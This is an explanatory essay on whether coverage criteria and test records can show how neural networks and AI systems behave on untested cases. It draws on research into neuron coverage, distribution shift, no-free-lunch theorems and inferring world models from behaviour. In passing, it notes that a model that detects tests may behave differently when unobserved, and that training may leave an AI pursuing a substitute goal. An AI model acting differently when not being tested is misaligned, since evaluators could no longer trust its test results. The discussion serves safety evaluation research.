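*Testing Deep Neural Networks* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2018) adapts MC/DC, a criterion for testing ordinary programs that requires each condition to change a decision by itself. Its sign-sign coverage treats a unit in one layer as the condition and a unit in the next layer as the decision. For each such pair, the tests must include two inputs between which both units change sign while every other unit in the earlier layer keeps its sign. This is more demanding than neuron coverage, but it still ignores the size of each unit's output. Each unit in the two-unit network has the same sign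 at 20, where the prediction fails, as at 11.

A different approach is to compare tests with the training data. Kim, Feldt and Yoo (2018), in *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy*, record the outputs of chosen units on each input, a list they call the activation trace. An input is surprising if its trace is unlike the traces of the training inputs. One version of the measure estimates how densely the training traces lie around the new one and takes the negative logarithm of that density. Another version, for networks that sort inputs into classes, is the ratio

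DSA(x) = dist_a / dist_b.

dist_a is the distance from the new trace to the nearest training trace in the class the network predicted, and dist_b is the distance from that training trace to its nearest neighbour in any other class. To compute *surprise coverage*, testers divide the range of surprise from 0 to an upper bound U into equal buckets and find the share of buckets that contain a test.

Surprise has no upper limit, so the tester has to choose U. Kim, Feldt and Yoo mention that a picture of a traffic sign is irrelevant to a network that classifies animals, however surprising it is. In the two-unit network, the choice of U determines whether full coverage finds the fault. If surprise is the distance to the nearest training trace, an input of 12.5 has a surprise of about 0.71. With U set at 0.7, tests can fill every bucket without reaching a failing input. If U is 10 and there are ten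 buckets, filling the top one requires an input above 18, which reveals the fault. To choose U well, the tester needs to know how far from the training data the network will have to work.

Yuan, Pang and Wang (2021), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing*, wanted a criterion with no thresholds, sections or bounds for the tester to choose. Their Neural Coverage, or NLC, measures how widely the outputs of a layer's units vary over the tests, and how they vary together. For a layer with m units, it is the average size of all the variances and covariances:

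NLC = (1/m²) Σᵢ Σⱼ |cov(nᵢ, nⱼ)|.

The score for the whole network is the sum over its layers. On the two-unit network, tests at 1 and 11 score about 7.6, while tests at 1 and 101 score about 2,280. The wider pair reveals the fault, because f(101) is −354. A search for higher NLC would therefore soon have found it, but a tester who had only the score of 7.6 could not tell whether to continue testing.

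### Does raising coverage help to find failures?

Testers could use coverage to search for inputs on which a network fails, to compare how varied two test suites are, or to decide when to stop testing. Most of the early evidence for coverage concerned the search for failures.

Pei and colleagues built a tool that takes several networks trained for the same task and gradually alters an input until they disagree, while also trying to activate new units. In one case, a driving network correctly turned left at a bend but turned right into the guardrail when the tool darkened the picture slightly. The tool found thousands of such errors, about one per second on average, and retraining on the altered inputs raised accuracy by up to 3 percent.

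Much of this success came from looking for disagreements, which doesn't require coverage. In three runs on handwritten digits, Pei and colleagues compared the tool with and without the coverage goal. With the goal, it found fewer disagreements each time (776 instead of 871 in one run), but the altered images differed more from the originals. The researchers argue that this variety is useful because a tool can easily produce many inputs that all fail for the same reason. They didn't count how many different reasons for failure each version found.

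Adversarial examples are inputs with small, deliberate changes that make a network give a wrong answer. Ma and colleagues found that adding them to ordinary test data raised coverage, and suggested that higher coverage may indicate a better chance of finding defects. Kim, Feldt and Yoo found that surprise could distinguish adversarial examples from ordinary images. On photographs of ten kinds of object, their detector would rank a random adversarial example above a random ordinary image about 95 percent of the time. Choosing retraining inputs with a wide range of surprise also improved accuracy on adversarial examples by up to 77.5 percent.

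Zenan Li and colleagues soon questioned such measures in a short 2019 paper, *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading*. Harel-Canada and colleagues describe this and similar early work as preliminary because it relied on standard adversarial attacks and considered only how many defects the tests found. Their larger study also considered whether the test images look natural and whether the network's answers to them are spread evenly over the possible classes.

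They took two standard methods of making adversarial examples and added a term that rewarded spreading activity over more units. They used these to generate 2,095 test suites, containing over 200,000 images, for eight networks that recognised digits, classified photographs or steered cars. They then checked how neuron coverage correlated with each quality.

| Quality of the test suite | Strong positive correlation with coverage | Negative correlation with coverage |
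|---|---|---|
| Share of attacks that succeed | 2 of 64 results | 33 of 64 |
| Natural-looking images | 1 of 64 | 44 of 64 |
| Even spread of answers over classes | 3 of 64 | 21 of 64 |

These figures are strong evidence against making coverage a goal of the search, but weaker evidence about coverage as a measure of tests made for other reasons. An attack that must also activate more units is optimized for two goals, so it may succeed less often even if coverage is a useful measure. Harel-Canada and colleagues say that they found a lack of correlation and do not claim that neuron coverage is useless.

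In 2020 Shenao Yan and colleagues found that a search guided by coverage exposed fewer failures than one that followed the gradient, which shows how each small change to an input would affect the network's error. They also found that retraining on test suites with higher coverage did not reliably improve the networks. Yang, Shi and colleagues repeated the study in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), using four datasets and nine networks, and confirmed both results. In addition, they compared retraining on altered images that raised coverage with retraining on those that did not. The resulting networks were similar in quality, with no statistically significant difference.

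One of their results favours the coverage-guided search. Retraining on failures found with the gradient did not repair those found by the coverage-guided search, and vice versa. The two searches therefore found different weaknesses, and a tester who used only the gradient would have missed some. Yan and colleagues had suspected that this was because the coverage-guided search could also rotate and blur images, while the gradient method only adjusted pixel values. Yang and colleagues limited the coverage-guided search to adjusting pixel values too, and retraining with the gradient method still did not repair the failures it found. This doesn't prove that counting units made the difference, since the two searches also choose their changes in different ways.

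### Coverage in language models

Most of these studies examined image-processing networks. Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Antidote or Placebo?*, tested seven coverage criteria on transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models. One of their experiments addresses a gap in Ma and colleagues' argument. Adding adversarial examples to a test suite raises coverage, but this could be because the examples cause errors or simply because they are new.

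To separate the two explanations, Ren and colleagues started with 5,000 texts that a model classified correctly. They added either 5,000 altered copies that the model still got right, which they call noise, or 5,000 altered copies that it got wrong. For example, when a model had to decide whether two questions meant the same thing, misspelling "How" as "Htow" left its answer unchanged, while misspelling "medicine" as "medicwne" reversed it.

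Both kinds of copy raised coverage by nearly the same amount. In models of the type that includes GPT-2 and LLaMA, neuron boundary coverage rose by 21.6 percentage points with noise and 22.1 points with errors. Over all models and criteria, the paper puts the extra coverage from errors at 0.32 percent in its headline figure and 0.28 percent in its detailed discussion, while the differences in its results table average about 0.23 percentage points. On any of these figures, coverage barely distinguishes a text the model gets wrong from a harmless misspelling. The difference was statistically significant for several criteria, so it is probably real, but it is too small to help a tester much.

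Ren and colleagues also tried using coverage to guide a search. Starting from 1,000 texts, they made random changes, such as replacing words with synonyms or changing the tense, until they had 10,000 new texts. In the guided versions of the search, they kept a new text to alter further if it raised coverage.

| Search | Texts that caused an error, out of 10,000 |
|---|---|
| Random alterations | 1,589 |
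| Guided by neuron coverage | 1,604 |
| Guided by strong neuron activation coverage | 1,801 |
| Guided by neuron boundary coverage | 1,815 |
| Guided by all three | 2,045 |

The abstract reports an improvement of 4.56 percent, but the introduction reports 3.35 percent, a figure that appears in none of the results tables. The 4.56 is the difference in percentage points between 15.89 and 20.45 percent in the table, which means the combined search found about 29 percent more errors. The gain from neuron coverage alone, 15 texts in 10,000, could easily be due to chance.

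On translation and summarization, the combined search also lowered the models' BLEU score, which measures how closely a text matches a reference version, by 10.65 percent, compared with 7.11 percent for random alterations. But the combined search took longer, more than two hours for these tasks. Ren and colleagues gave every method the same number of texts, not the same amount of time, so the comparison doesn't show whether making more random alterations would have found as many errors.

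The models were small and old compared with the leading models of 2026. Five of the six date from 2018 or 2019, and the largest, a version of LLaMA from 2023, has 7 billion weights. Ren and colleagues found similar patterns in models with 110 million, 220 million and 7 billion weights, which is some reason to expect the same in somewhat larger ones. It is little evidence about models that can work through long tasks and use tools, because the tests only had models classify, translate or summarize short texts.

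The way Ren and colleagues counted units may also matter. A language model computes each unit's output separately for every token, and they averaged these outputs over the whole text. A unit that responds strongly to one word in a hundred would then have an average close to zero, so its response might not count. They suggest that criteria designed for transformers might work better, for example by including the intermediate values that determine how strongly each token draws on the others.

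### Can coverage measure how varied the tests are?

There is better evidence that coverage reflects the diversity of a test suite. Pei and colleagues compared pairs of handwritten digits on the network with 268 units, of which a typical image activated about 84. Images of the same digit shared about 74 active units on average, compared with about 46 for images of different digits. A test suite with many kinds of digit should therefore cover more units than one with few. Yuan and colleagues reported that the coverage measure NLC was significantly correlated with the diversity of test suites for both images and text.

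Checking such a claim requires an independent way to tell which test suite is more diverse. Yuan and colleagues compared 10,000 real images with sets at least as large, made by adding random noise to just 100 images. They assumed a good criterion would give the real images the highest score. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, object that noisy copies that look alike to a person may not look alike to a network.

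They gave a counterexample based on the pattern of activity inside a network. When they chose the 100 images to represent different patterns, noisy copies of those images stayed very close to the full test set. Noisy copies of 100 images with similar patterns differed from the full set about 140 times as much. A small, well-chosen set of originals can therefore keep most of the diversity, as measured by the network's activity.

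Ren and colleagues used a similar test on language models, so the objection applies to their test too. They compared a set of original texts with sets of slightly altered copies of a few texts. Coverage ranked the sets in the expected order in 26 of 33 combinations of criterion, setting and model for classification, and in 18 of 22 for translation and summarization. Most of the exceptions involved NLC or thresholds so low that all the sets scored close to 100 percent.

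Another experiment is less open to this objection because it didn't depend on altered copies. Ren and colleagues compared 2,500 texts from one category, 5,000 texts from the same category, and 5,000 texts split equally between two categories. Coverage increased in that order, as expected, in 30 of 33 cases. For LLaMA, doubling the number of texts from one category raised neuron boundary coverage only from 31.3 to 32.7 percent, while the set with two categories reached 45.0 percent.

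So coverage might have shown the refund analyst that 3,000 conversations reworded from 120 enquiries were less varied than 3,000 separate ones. An analyst who knows where the conversations came from doesn't need coverage to see this. It would be more useful for a test suite of unknown origin, or for choosing which of many unlabelled conversations to check by hand. Even then, the analyst could use the score to compare test suites but not to find out what is missing from them. Two sets of conversations could be equally varied even if only one included cancelled flights.

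### Can coverage show when to stop testing?

A stopping rule needs a score that rises towards a known maximum. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues argue that a coverage score must therefore never fall when a test is added, must not depend on the order of the tests, and must have an upper limit. The basic form of NLC has no upper limit, and adding tests can lower its score.

They illustrate this with a single unit, for which NLC is the variance of its outputs. Two tests with outputs of 10 and −10 give a variance of 100. If a tester adds two more, with outputs of 5 and −5, the variance falls to 62.5, so the larger test suite scores lower even though it includes every test in the smaller one.

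Yuan and colleagues had proposed a remedy, ignoring any test that would lower the score, but this makes the score depend on the order of the tests. If the tests with outputs of 10 and −10 come first, the other two are ignored and the score stays at 100. If the tests with outputs of 5 and −5 come first, the score starts at 25 and adding the other two raises it to 62.5. The same four tests can therefore give scores that differ by 37.5 points.

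The differences were smaller on real networks but still noticeable. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues shuffled the same test images 20 times for each of three networks and two datasets. The gap between the highest and lowest score was 0.8 to 4.2 percent on a set of small photographs and 7.5 to 10.4 percent on ImageNet, which has larger and more varied images. A developer who saw the score rise by 5 percent after adding tests could not be sure the new tests caused the increase.

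They also found that the last layer contributed over 89 percent of the total, so the score barely measures the rest of the network. They suggest reporting each layer separately. They also propose replacing the sum of covariances with the determinant of the covariance matrix, which differs between some patterns that have the same sum, but they acknowledge that this would not solve the problems with order and upper limits. NLC can still guide a search. They say that Yuan and colleagues properly designed the experiment that used it this way and found more varied errors.

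Criteria that count units or sections avoid these problems. An extra test can't reduce coverage, the order of the tests doesn't matter, and the maximum is 100 percent. But a test set with little variety may be enough to reach that maximum. With a threshold of 0.25, the language model BERT reached 100 percent neuron coverage both on the original texts that Ren and colleagues used and on the set made of slightly altered copies of a few texts. A tester who stopped at 100 percent would have accepted either set. Raising the threshold lowers the score, but then the tester needs another basis for deciding which threshold and score are high enough.

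Evidence that networks are reliable once their tests reach a certain coverage score could be one reason to think that score shows enough testing. In *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2019) looked for a relationship between coverage and robustness, which is a network's ability to give the same answer when someone changes the input slightly. They trained 25 image classifiers, attacked them in three ways, and retrained them on the resulting adversarial examples, which gave them 100 networks. For each network they calculated eight measures of coverage, two of robustness, and fifteen of how well attacks and defences worked.

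The study found only a limited correlation between coverage and robustness, and concluded that improving coverage does not help make a network more robust. It examined one kind of reliability in image classifiers that are now old, but it directly tested the assumption behind a coverage target and found evidence against it. No later study described here identifies a coverage score above which a network can be trusted.

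Even if neuron coverage correlated perfectly with robustness, it would not give the refund analyst a limit on the error rate. That limit depends on how many conversations the airline tested and how it chose them, and a suite with 100 percent neuron coverage could contain 50 conversations or 50,000.

Neuron coverage is also hard to use in practice. Measuring it requires access to the outputs of individual units, which is why Ren and colleagues used only models with public weights. An airline that rents a language model from a company usually has no such access. Even if it did, an analyst could seldom work out from an uncovered unit what to test next. In an ordinary refund program, an uncovered line might contain the condition "if the airline cancelled the flight", and a tester who read it would know which booking to try. A unit in a language model isn't labelled with the condition that activates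 it. Researchers may be able to work out what some units or groups of units represent, but predictions based on that knowledge would rest on the interpretation, not on the share of units that the tests had activated.

Neuron coverage could give the analyst at best a hint about the two refund rules that fit all the March conversations. If the first conversations of the storm week activated units that no March conversation had, the analyst would have a reason to check those conversations before relying on either rule. But the rules would disagree about every non-refundable ticket on a cancelled flight even if the new conversations activated no new units.

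## What can tested behaviour tell us about cases unlike those tested?

The refund rule was right about 3,000 conversations in March, but neither that record nor a coverage score shows whether the rule will hold in a week of storms. The record is still some evidence that it will. Its strength depends on whether the storms bring more of the kinds of conversation that occurred in March or kinds that could not have occurred then.

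### More cases of a familiar kind

Suppose group bookings made up 1 percent of enquiries in March and will make up 20 percent in July, while no other kind of enquiry becomes more common. The March tests showed that the rule's error rate was at most 0.1 percent. In the worst case, the rate was exactly 0.1 percent and every error was on a group booking, so the rule was wrong about one group booking in ten. At that rate, its overall error rate in July would be a tenth of 20 percent, or 2 percent.

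The same reasoning works for any change in the mix. If no input is more than k times as common under the new distribution D′ as under the tested distribution D, then

err_D′(h) ≤ k × err_D(h),

because each miss counts at most k times as much as before. Germain, Habrard and colleagues (2015), in *A New PAC-Bayesian Perspective on Domain Adaptation*, proved a general version for predictors that combine several rules by vote. For a single rule, it reduces to this bound plus a term for inputs that the tests could not have produced.

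If k is 20, the analyst would need 60,000 correct March predictions, instead of 3,000, to keep the July limit at 0.1 percent. Correct predictions on 3,000 conversations drawn from July's mix would give the same limit.

The bound can be far too pessimistic when only a rare kind of case becomes more common. If enquiries about lost passports rise from one in 10,000 to one in 100, then k is 100 and the bound is 10 percent. But even if the rule is wrong about every lost-passport enquiry, those enquiries add only 1 percentage point to the error rate, and the others add less than 0.1. An analyst who can list the kinds of enquiry and their frequencies can therefore prove a limit of about 1.1 percent.

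Those frequencies are often the least reliable part of the correction. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) notes that much of the research on such shifts assumes that the frequency ratio either has an upper limit or is known exactly. Analysts usually have to estimate the ratio, and *Estimating Unbounded Density Ratios* (2025) warns that corrections based on these estimates can be fragile even when the shift seems minor.

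The limit k must hold for every input, not just for every label. An airline might count its group bookings and find them 20 times as common in July as in March. But if July's groups are mostly stranded school parties writing at midnight, some of their conversations may be hundreds of times as common as in March, or entirely new. As with the original limit, the assistant must also stay the same.

### Cases outside the tested region

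No finite k covers a case that the tests could never have produced. Let w be the share of cases in use that lie outside the tested region, and suppose the remaining cases have the same mix as the tests. The rule misses at most a share ε of the cases inside the region and could miss every case outside it, so

error rate in use ≤ (1 − w)ε + w.

Suppose 5 percent of the year's enquiries concern flights that the airline cancelled, and March had none. More March tests then hardly lower the guaranteed limit:

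| March tests, all predicted correctly | Limit for enquiries like those in March | Limit for the whole year |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 5.95% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 5.10% |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 5.0001% |

The real error rate may be much lower, since the rule may be right about every cancelled flight. The analyst can't determine from the March tests where the rate lies within a range about five percentage points wide.

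Economists call this an identification problem rather than one of statistical precision. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, gives the example of a survey that some people don't answer. A larger survey gives a more precise average for those who answer, but it also includes more people who don't. If nothing is known about why they don't answer, their share of the population determines how wide the range of possible averages for the whole population is. Narrowing that range takes better data rather than more data of the same kind.

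For the refund rule, better data means conversations about cancelled flights. If the analyst is tested on 300 of these and predicts them all correctly, the limit for them falls to 1 percent, and the limit for the whole year falls from 5.1 to about 0.15 percent. (Each of the two limits used here holds with 95 percent confidence, so both hold with at least 90 percent confidence.) Even three million more March tests could not lower the limit for the whole year that far.

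Without such data, only an assumption can narrow the range. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) describes a compromise called a bounded-variation assumption, which limits how far the unobserved cases may differ from the observed ones. If the analyst assumes that the error rate on cancelled flights is at most two percentage points higher than in March, the limit for the year is about 0.2 percent. The analyst then needs a reason for choosing two points rather than 50. Stronger assumptions give stronger conclusions but make them less believable, a trade-off Manski calls the law of decreasing credibility.

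### Why the record cannot choose between rules

The philosopher Nelson Goodman showed in 1955 that the same record can fit conflicting predictions about new cases equally well. An object is *grue* if it is examined before a certain future date and is green, or if it is not examined before that date and is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" therefore fit the record equally well, but the second predicts that emeralds first examined after the date will be blue.

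Rejecting "grue" because its definition mentions a date doesn't solve the problem. Suppose *bleen* means blue if observed before the date and green otherwise. Someone who grew up with the words "grue" and "bleen" would define "green" as grue if observed before the date and bleen otherwise, so for them "green" would be the word whose definition mentions a date. Manski suggests that the ordinary prediction is credible because of other knowledge about the world. A scientist who knows how colour depends on light, and who assumes that the physical properties of objects are stable, has a reason to expect green emeralds.

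Rules like "grue" are less strange for an AI than for emeralds, because a company may replace an assistant's language model on a particular date, and a model that detects tests may behave differently when it isn't being tested. The two refund rules that fit the March record have the same structure, with a cancelled flight in place of the date.

No choice of tests can distinguish two hypotheses that differ only in conditions where tests can't be run. *ExpEvolve* (2026) proves this for an agent that can experiment in one environment but has to perform in another. If two hypotheses give the same probabilities for the result of every experiment in the first environment, they give the same probabilities for the entire record of results, so the record can't favour either one. This holds even if the agent chooses each experiment in light of the earlier results.

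### No free lunch

David Wolpert's no-free-lunch theorem, from the 1990s, is a mathematical version of this worry. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) illustrates it with bowls of oatmeal that are hot or cold, bright or dull, and reeking or not, which makes eight kinds. Someone has tasted six kinds and wants to predict whether the other two are tasty.

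There are four possibilities: both are tasty, neither is, only the first is, or only the second is. Any prediction about the two will be entirely right in one of these cases, half right in two, and entirely wrong in one. If all four are equally likely, every method of prediction is right half the time on average, whether it extends the pattern in the first six bowls, reverses it, or ignores it.

*What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (Wolpert, 2020) compares two scientists who test several learning methods on data set aside for the purpose. One adopts the method with the fewest errors, and the other adopts the method with the most. Averaged over all possible functions, they do equally well on cases outside the data. Under the same averaging, the airline would do as well on untested cases with the refund rule that had the worst record as with the one that had the best.

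The theorem is compatible with the 0.1 percent limit, which holds for any function the assistant might compute. The limit implies only that bad rules are seldom right about all of 3,000 different conversations. The theorem assumes that every pattern of refunds is equally likely, and on that assumption the analyst has just seen one of those rare events, because a rule fixed in advance had only a one in 2^3,000 chance of doing so well. A far better explanation is that refunds in March follow a pattern. Even someone who had given this explanation a one-in-a-billion chance beforehand would now find it overwhelmingly more likely than luck.

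The same argument doesn't apply to the storm week, because we would be just as likely to see the March record if the rule failed whenever the airline cancelled a flight.

### Which regularities may we assume?

The usual reply to Wolpert is that real systems are not functions picked at random. Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that giving every possible function the same probability amounts to assuming that learning is impossible. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, propose a general preference for simple functions, those that a short program can compute. They describe a method that performs well on all problems with enough structure to compress. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) likewise argues that a preference for simplicity is enough for learning when the data are simple.

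Wolpert objects that such arguments replace one assumption about the world with another. Showing that some functions are more common than others doesn't show that a particular method works well on the common ones. Manski knows of no serious basis for believing that simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true, and points out that simple parts often combine into complex wholes, as molecules do in cells.

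Choosing the simpler refund rule may well be a mistake. "Refund if the ticket is refundable" is shorter than the version with an exception for cancelled flights, but an assistant that follows the airline's policy will pay refunds on cancelled flights. The reason to prefer the longer rule comes from knowing the policy, which isn't in the test record.

Both sides accept that a method cannot learn without some assumption. Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out that many standard methods ask the user to supply one, as a list of hypotheses to consider, and that learning theory can justify such a method only relative to that list. The dispute is therefore about which regularities an observer may assume, and how much the observer can infer from a particular assumption.

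### Assuming that the AI is good at its task

It is natural to assume that an AI that makes decisions understands its environment and chooses well. Bellot and colleagues worked out what an observer could predict from that assumption. They assume that the AI acts as if it had a *world model*, a set of cause-and-effect rules that give the probable results of any decision, even after someone artificially changes part of the environment. They don't claim that the AI actually contains such a model.

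Two further assumptions are that the world model is *grounded* and that the AI always takes the decision with the best expected result according to that model. A grounded model gives the right probabilities, for every possible decision, for everything the observer can measure in the original environment. The observer knows what counts as a good result and has unlimited data on what follows each decision, so any remaining uncertainty is not due to a shortage of tests.

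An AI is *weakly predictable* in new conditions if the observer can rule out at least one decision because, under every world model that fits the observations, some other decision is better. It is *strongly predictable* if the observer can rule out every decision but one. Weak predictability may be enough for safety if the decision ruled out is the dangerous one. If the AI has only two options, the two kinds are the same, because ruling out one option leaves the other.

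### Two world models for one medical AI

In their medical example, an AI chooses between treatment 0 and treatment 1. Patients come in five equally common types, but nobody can see a patient's type. Blood pressure is either 0 or 1, and it is 1 for two of the types. Doctors now want to use the AI for patients who take a second drug that fixes blood pressure at 1.

The table shows two world models, A and B, that fit everything the observer has seen. Each cell gives the result of treatment 0, then the result of treatment 1.

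| Patient type | Usual blood pressure | Without the drug (A and B) | With the drug, model A | With the drug, model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | fails / works | fails / works | fails / works |
| 2 | 0 | fails / works | fails / fails | works / fails |
| 3 | 0 | works / fails | fails / works | works / fails |
| 4 | 1 | works / works | works / works | works / works |
| 5 | 0 | fails / fails | fails / works | works / fails |
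| Success rate | | 40% / 60% | 20% / 80% | 80% / 40% |

Without the drug, the models are identical, and an AI with either one would choose treatment 1. With the drug, an AI with model A would still choose treatment 1, but an AI with model B would switch to treatment 0. The models agree about types 1 and 4 because their blood pressure was already 1, so the drug changes nothing for them. They disagree about the other three types, and no amount of data from patients without the drug can show how these people would respond at a blood pressure of 1.

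### When the observations are enough

Bellot and colleagues proved exactly when an observer can rule out a decision. Let Y be the result, on a scale from 0 to 1, and suppose the new conditions fix a variable Z at the value z. The AI also has some information c about the case. The observer can rule out decision b if and only if there is another decision a for which

E_a[Y | c, z] P_a(c, z) / (P_a(c, z) + 1 − P_a(z)) > (E_b[Y | c, z] P_b(c, z) + 1 − P_b(z)) / (P_b(c, z) + 1 − P_b(z)).

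P_a and E_a are probabilities and averages that the observer has measured in the original environment after decision a, and P_b and E_b are the corresponding values for decision b. The left side is the worst expected result of a that fits the observations, and the right side is the best expected result of b that fits them. The observer can rule out b only if the worst case for a is better than the best case for b.

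The medical AI has no information about individual patients, so c drops out and both denominators equal 1. The condition becomes

P_a(Y = 1, z) > P_b(Y = 1, z) + 1 − P_b(z).

The observer knows the results for patients whose blood pressure was already 1. For everyone else, a share of 1 − P(z), a treatment could always fail or always work. Treatment 1 worked for the 40 percent of patients in types 1 and 4, and it might work for all of the 60 percent whose blood pressure was 0, so its success rate is between 40 and 100 percent. Treatment 0 worked only for type 4, which is 20 percent of patients, so its success rate is between 20 and 80 percent. The observer can't rule out either treatment, because the best case for each is better than the worst case for the other.

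The share 1 − P(z) plays much the same part here as w did for the refund rule. If it were small enough, the AI would be predictable. Suppose patients with a blood pressure of 1 make up a share p of the population, and treatment 1 still works for all of them and treatment 0 for half. Treatment 1 then works for at least p of the whole population, and treatment 0 for at most p/2 + 1 − p. If p is above two thirds, treatment 1 does better even in its worst case than treatment 0 does in its best. An observer who had watched the AI in that population would then know, without any test involving the drug, that it would choose treatment 1.

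Predicting an AI's behaviour in untested conditions from its behaviour in tested ones depends as much on assumptions about the AI as on the data.

### Other changes and weaker assumptions

In the drug example, the observer knows exactly what will change. Suppose instead that the AI learns that something about blood pressure has changed, but the observer doesn't know what the AI thinks the change is. Bellot and colleagues prove that the observer then can't rule out any decision by the AI, whatever the earlier data were.

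A little information about the new conditions helps. For example, suppose a hospital has older patients, 90 percent of whom have a blood pressure of 1, compared with 40 percent in the original population. If the observer and the AI both know this figure, it limits how much worse treatment 1 could look than treatment 0 in the AI's world model. But the observer still can't rule out the medical AI choosing either treatment.

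The next table compares several versions of the example. Each figure is a lower limit on one treatment's success rate minus the other's in the AI's world model. A positive figure would rule out the other treatment, and −1 means the observer knows nothing.

| What the observer assumes | Treatment 1 minus treatment 0 | Treatment 0 minus treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Drug fixes blood pressure, world model exactly grounded | −0.40 | −0.80 |
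| The same, but the world model's probabilities may be off by up to 0.1 in total | −0.55 | −0.88 |
| The same as the first row, but the AI pursues a substitute goal that it meets in at least 90% of real successes | −0.64 | −0.82 |
| Older patients, 90% with a blood pressure of 1 | −0.55 | −1 |
| Unknown change | −1 | −1 |

The substitute goal in the third row matters because training may leave an AI pursuing something that was only correlated with success. In the example, the AI aims at its own notion of the patient's health rather than the test result the doctors measure. If the observer can't say how closely the two are related, the figures in that row also fall to −1.

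The limits become tighter, making prediction easier, if the observer has also watched the AI in experiments that fixed some of the relevant variables and the AI's world model is grounded in those experiments too. They also become tighter if the observer knows something about the causal structure, for instance that blood pressure and recovery have no hidden common cause after accounting for a third measured variable.

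Observers can learn even less from behaviour about what an AI expects would have happened under different circumstances. They might want to know whether, in the AI's world model, a patient would have had a different result if they had belonged to a different social group. Bellot and colleagues show that any behaviour is compatible with a world model in which the result would have been the same and with one in which it would have been very different.

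### If the AI does not choose the best option

The observer can easily allow for an AI whose choices are slightly worse than the best. If the AI may take any decision whose expected result is within λ of the best, the observer can rule out a decision only when its best case is more than λ below another decision's worst case. In the population where a share p of patients have a blood pressure of 1, setting λ to 0.1 raises the p needed to predict treatment 1 from 67 to about 73 percent.

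Language models often make mistakes that don't come from a near-tie between two good answers, as when Llama-2 failed a puzzle almost identical to one it had solved. If an AI can make systematic mistakes of unknown form, an observer can explain any behaviour by combining almost any goal with a suitable way of pursuing it badly. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves a similar result about inferring what humans want from what they do. It also argues that preferring simple explanations doesn't help, because some of the simplest are useless, such as "this person wants to do exactly what they did".

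The observer already knows what the person does in every situation that can arise, and so can predict the person in the same environment even though several explanations fit the behaviour. Some of these explanations lead to the same predictions in any environment. For example, an AI that always takes the best action for a goal will behave like one that always takes the worst action for the opposite goal. But other explanations lead to different predictions when the environment changes. An AI acting from habit will keep the habit when it stops working, while an AI that has a goal and understands its situation will do something else.

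Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, illustrates the difference with a thermostat. Someone who watches it warm a cold room could describe it as wanting the room to be at a certain temperature, and this description works well. But if an engineer replaces the heater with an air conditioner, the thermostat will make a cold room colder. An agent that kept the room warm after the change would need to keep track of what each machine does, but before the change it would behave identically to the thermostat.

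### If the tester can intervene

Swapping the heater for an air conditioner is a more informative test than watching the thermostat through another winter. A doctor could likewise test the medical AI on patients who take the second drug. If the AI chooses treatment 0 for them, model A is wrong, and if it chooses treatment 1, model B is wrong.

Such a test brings the new case into the tested region. Sometimes interventions also allow predictions about conditions that nobody has tried. Levine describes an agent that chooses between two treatments, where a hidden yes-or-no variable determines which one works. The tester sets the variable to "yes" with probability α, tells the agent the value of α, and gradually raises α until the agent switches treatments.

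Suppose the first treatment can work only when the variable is "yes", the second only when it is "no", and the agent switches from the second to the first when α reaches one third. At that point it must consider them equally good. If s and t are the success rates its behaviour implies for the first and second treatments when each can work, then s/3 = 2t/3, so s is twice t. The tester has learned this ratio from the agent's implicit world model, and it also applies to other decisions.

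Levine explains that Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt, two of the researchers behind the medical example, proved a theorem based on this idea. By repeating the procedure with many interventions, a tester can in almost all cases recover the cause-and-effect relations relevant to the agent's goal. The tester has to know the goal, and the agent has to know which intervention is in force and choose almost optimally under every one. Without further assumptions, the tester can't infer both the goal and the world model from behaviour alone, because many combinations of the two produce the same behaviour.

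*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to agents that take many steps to reach a goal. The tester offers the agent two targets, such as getting a certain result from an action exactly 29 or exactly 30 times in 100 attempts, and watches which it pursues. If the agent prefers 30 to both 29 and 31, its behaviour implies that the action produces the result about 30 percent of the time.

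The agent doesn't have to be nearly perfect. It only needs to succeed at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent on goals with up to n steps. If P is the true probability of a result, the tester's estimate is then off by at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

When P is 50 percent and n is 101, the error is at most 7 percentage points for a perfect agent and 10 points for one that succeeds half as often. But a tester can provably learn nothing about these probabilities from an agent known only to be good at goals it can reach in a single step.

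These results assume that the agent is competent across a wide range of goals or interventions, an assumption about behaviour that the tester may not have checked. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that real agents are competent only in some areas. They prove that any imperfect agent whose actions depend only on its current state and goal falls below any fixed standard on some sufficiently long goal.

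They therefore test one step at a time. Their procedure certifies a step, such as opening a door from a particular square, if the agent's choices between targets are consistent with the step's true probability of success. For certified steps, the tester can recover this probability more precisely than with the earlier method. In one comparison with 100-step goals, the error was guaranteed to be at most 0.67 percentage points, down from 5.31. They also prove that, for goals on which the agent performs badly, a tester can always construct an incorrect model of the environment in which the agent's behaviour looks competent.

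One experiment used a simulated maze with 625 squares, with a key and a door at certified steps and a pen and paper at uncertified ones. The agent reliably fetched the key and opened the door by a nearly optimal route. When its task was to write on the paper, it moved erratically and often got stuck in loops. Someone who had watched only the first task would have had no warning of this.

The procedure shows where a tester may combine observed skills into predictions about longer tasks. But to certify a step, the tester must know its probability of success or estimate it well. The tester can do this in a simulator or where there are plenty of records, but not in conditions that nobody has observed.

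## What evidence beyond test results can support predictions about new cases?

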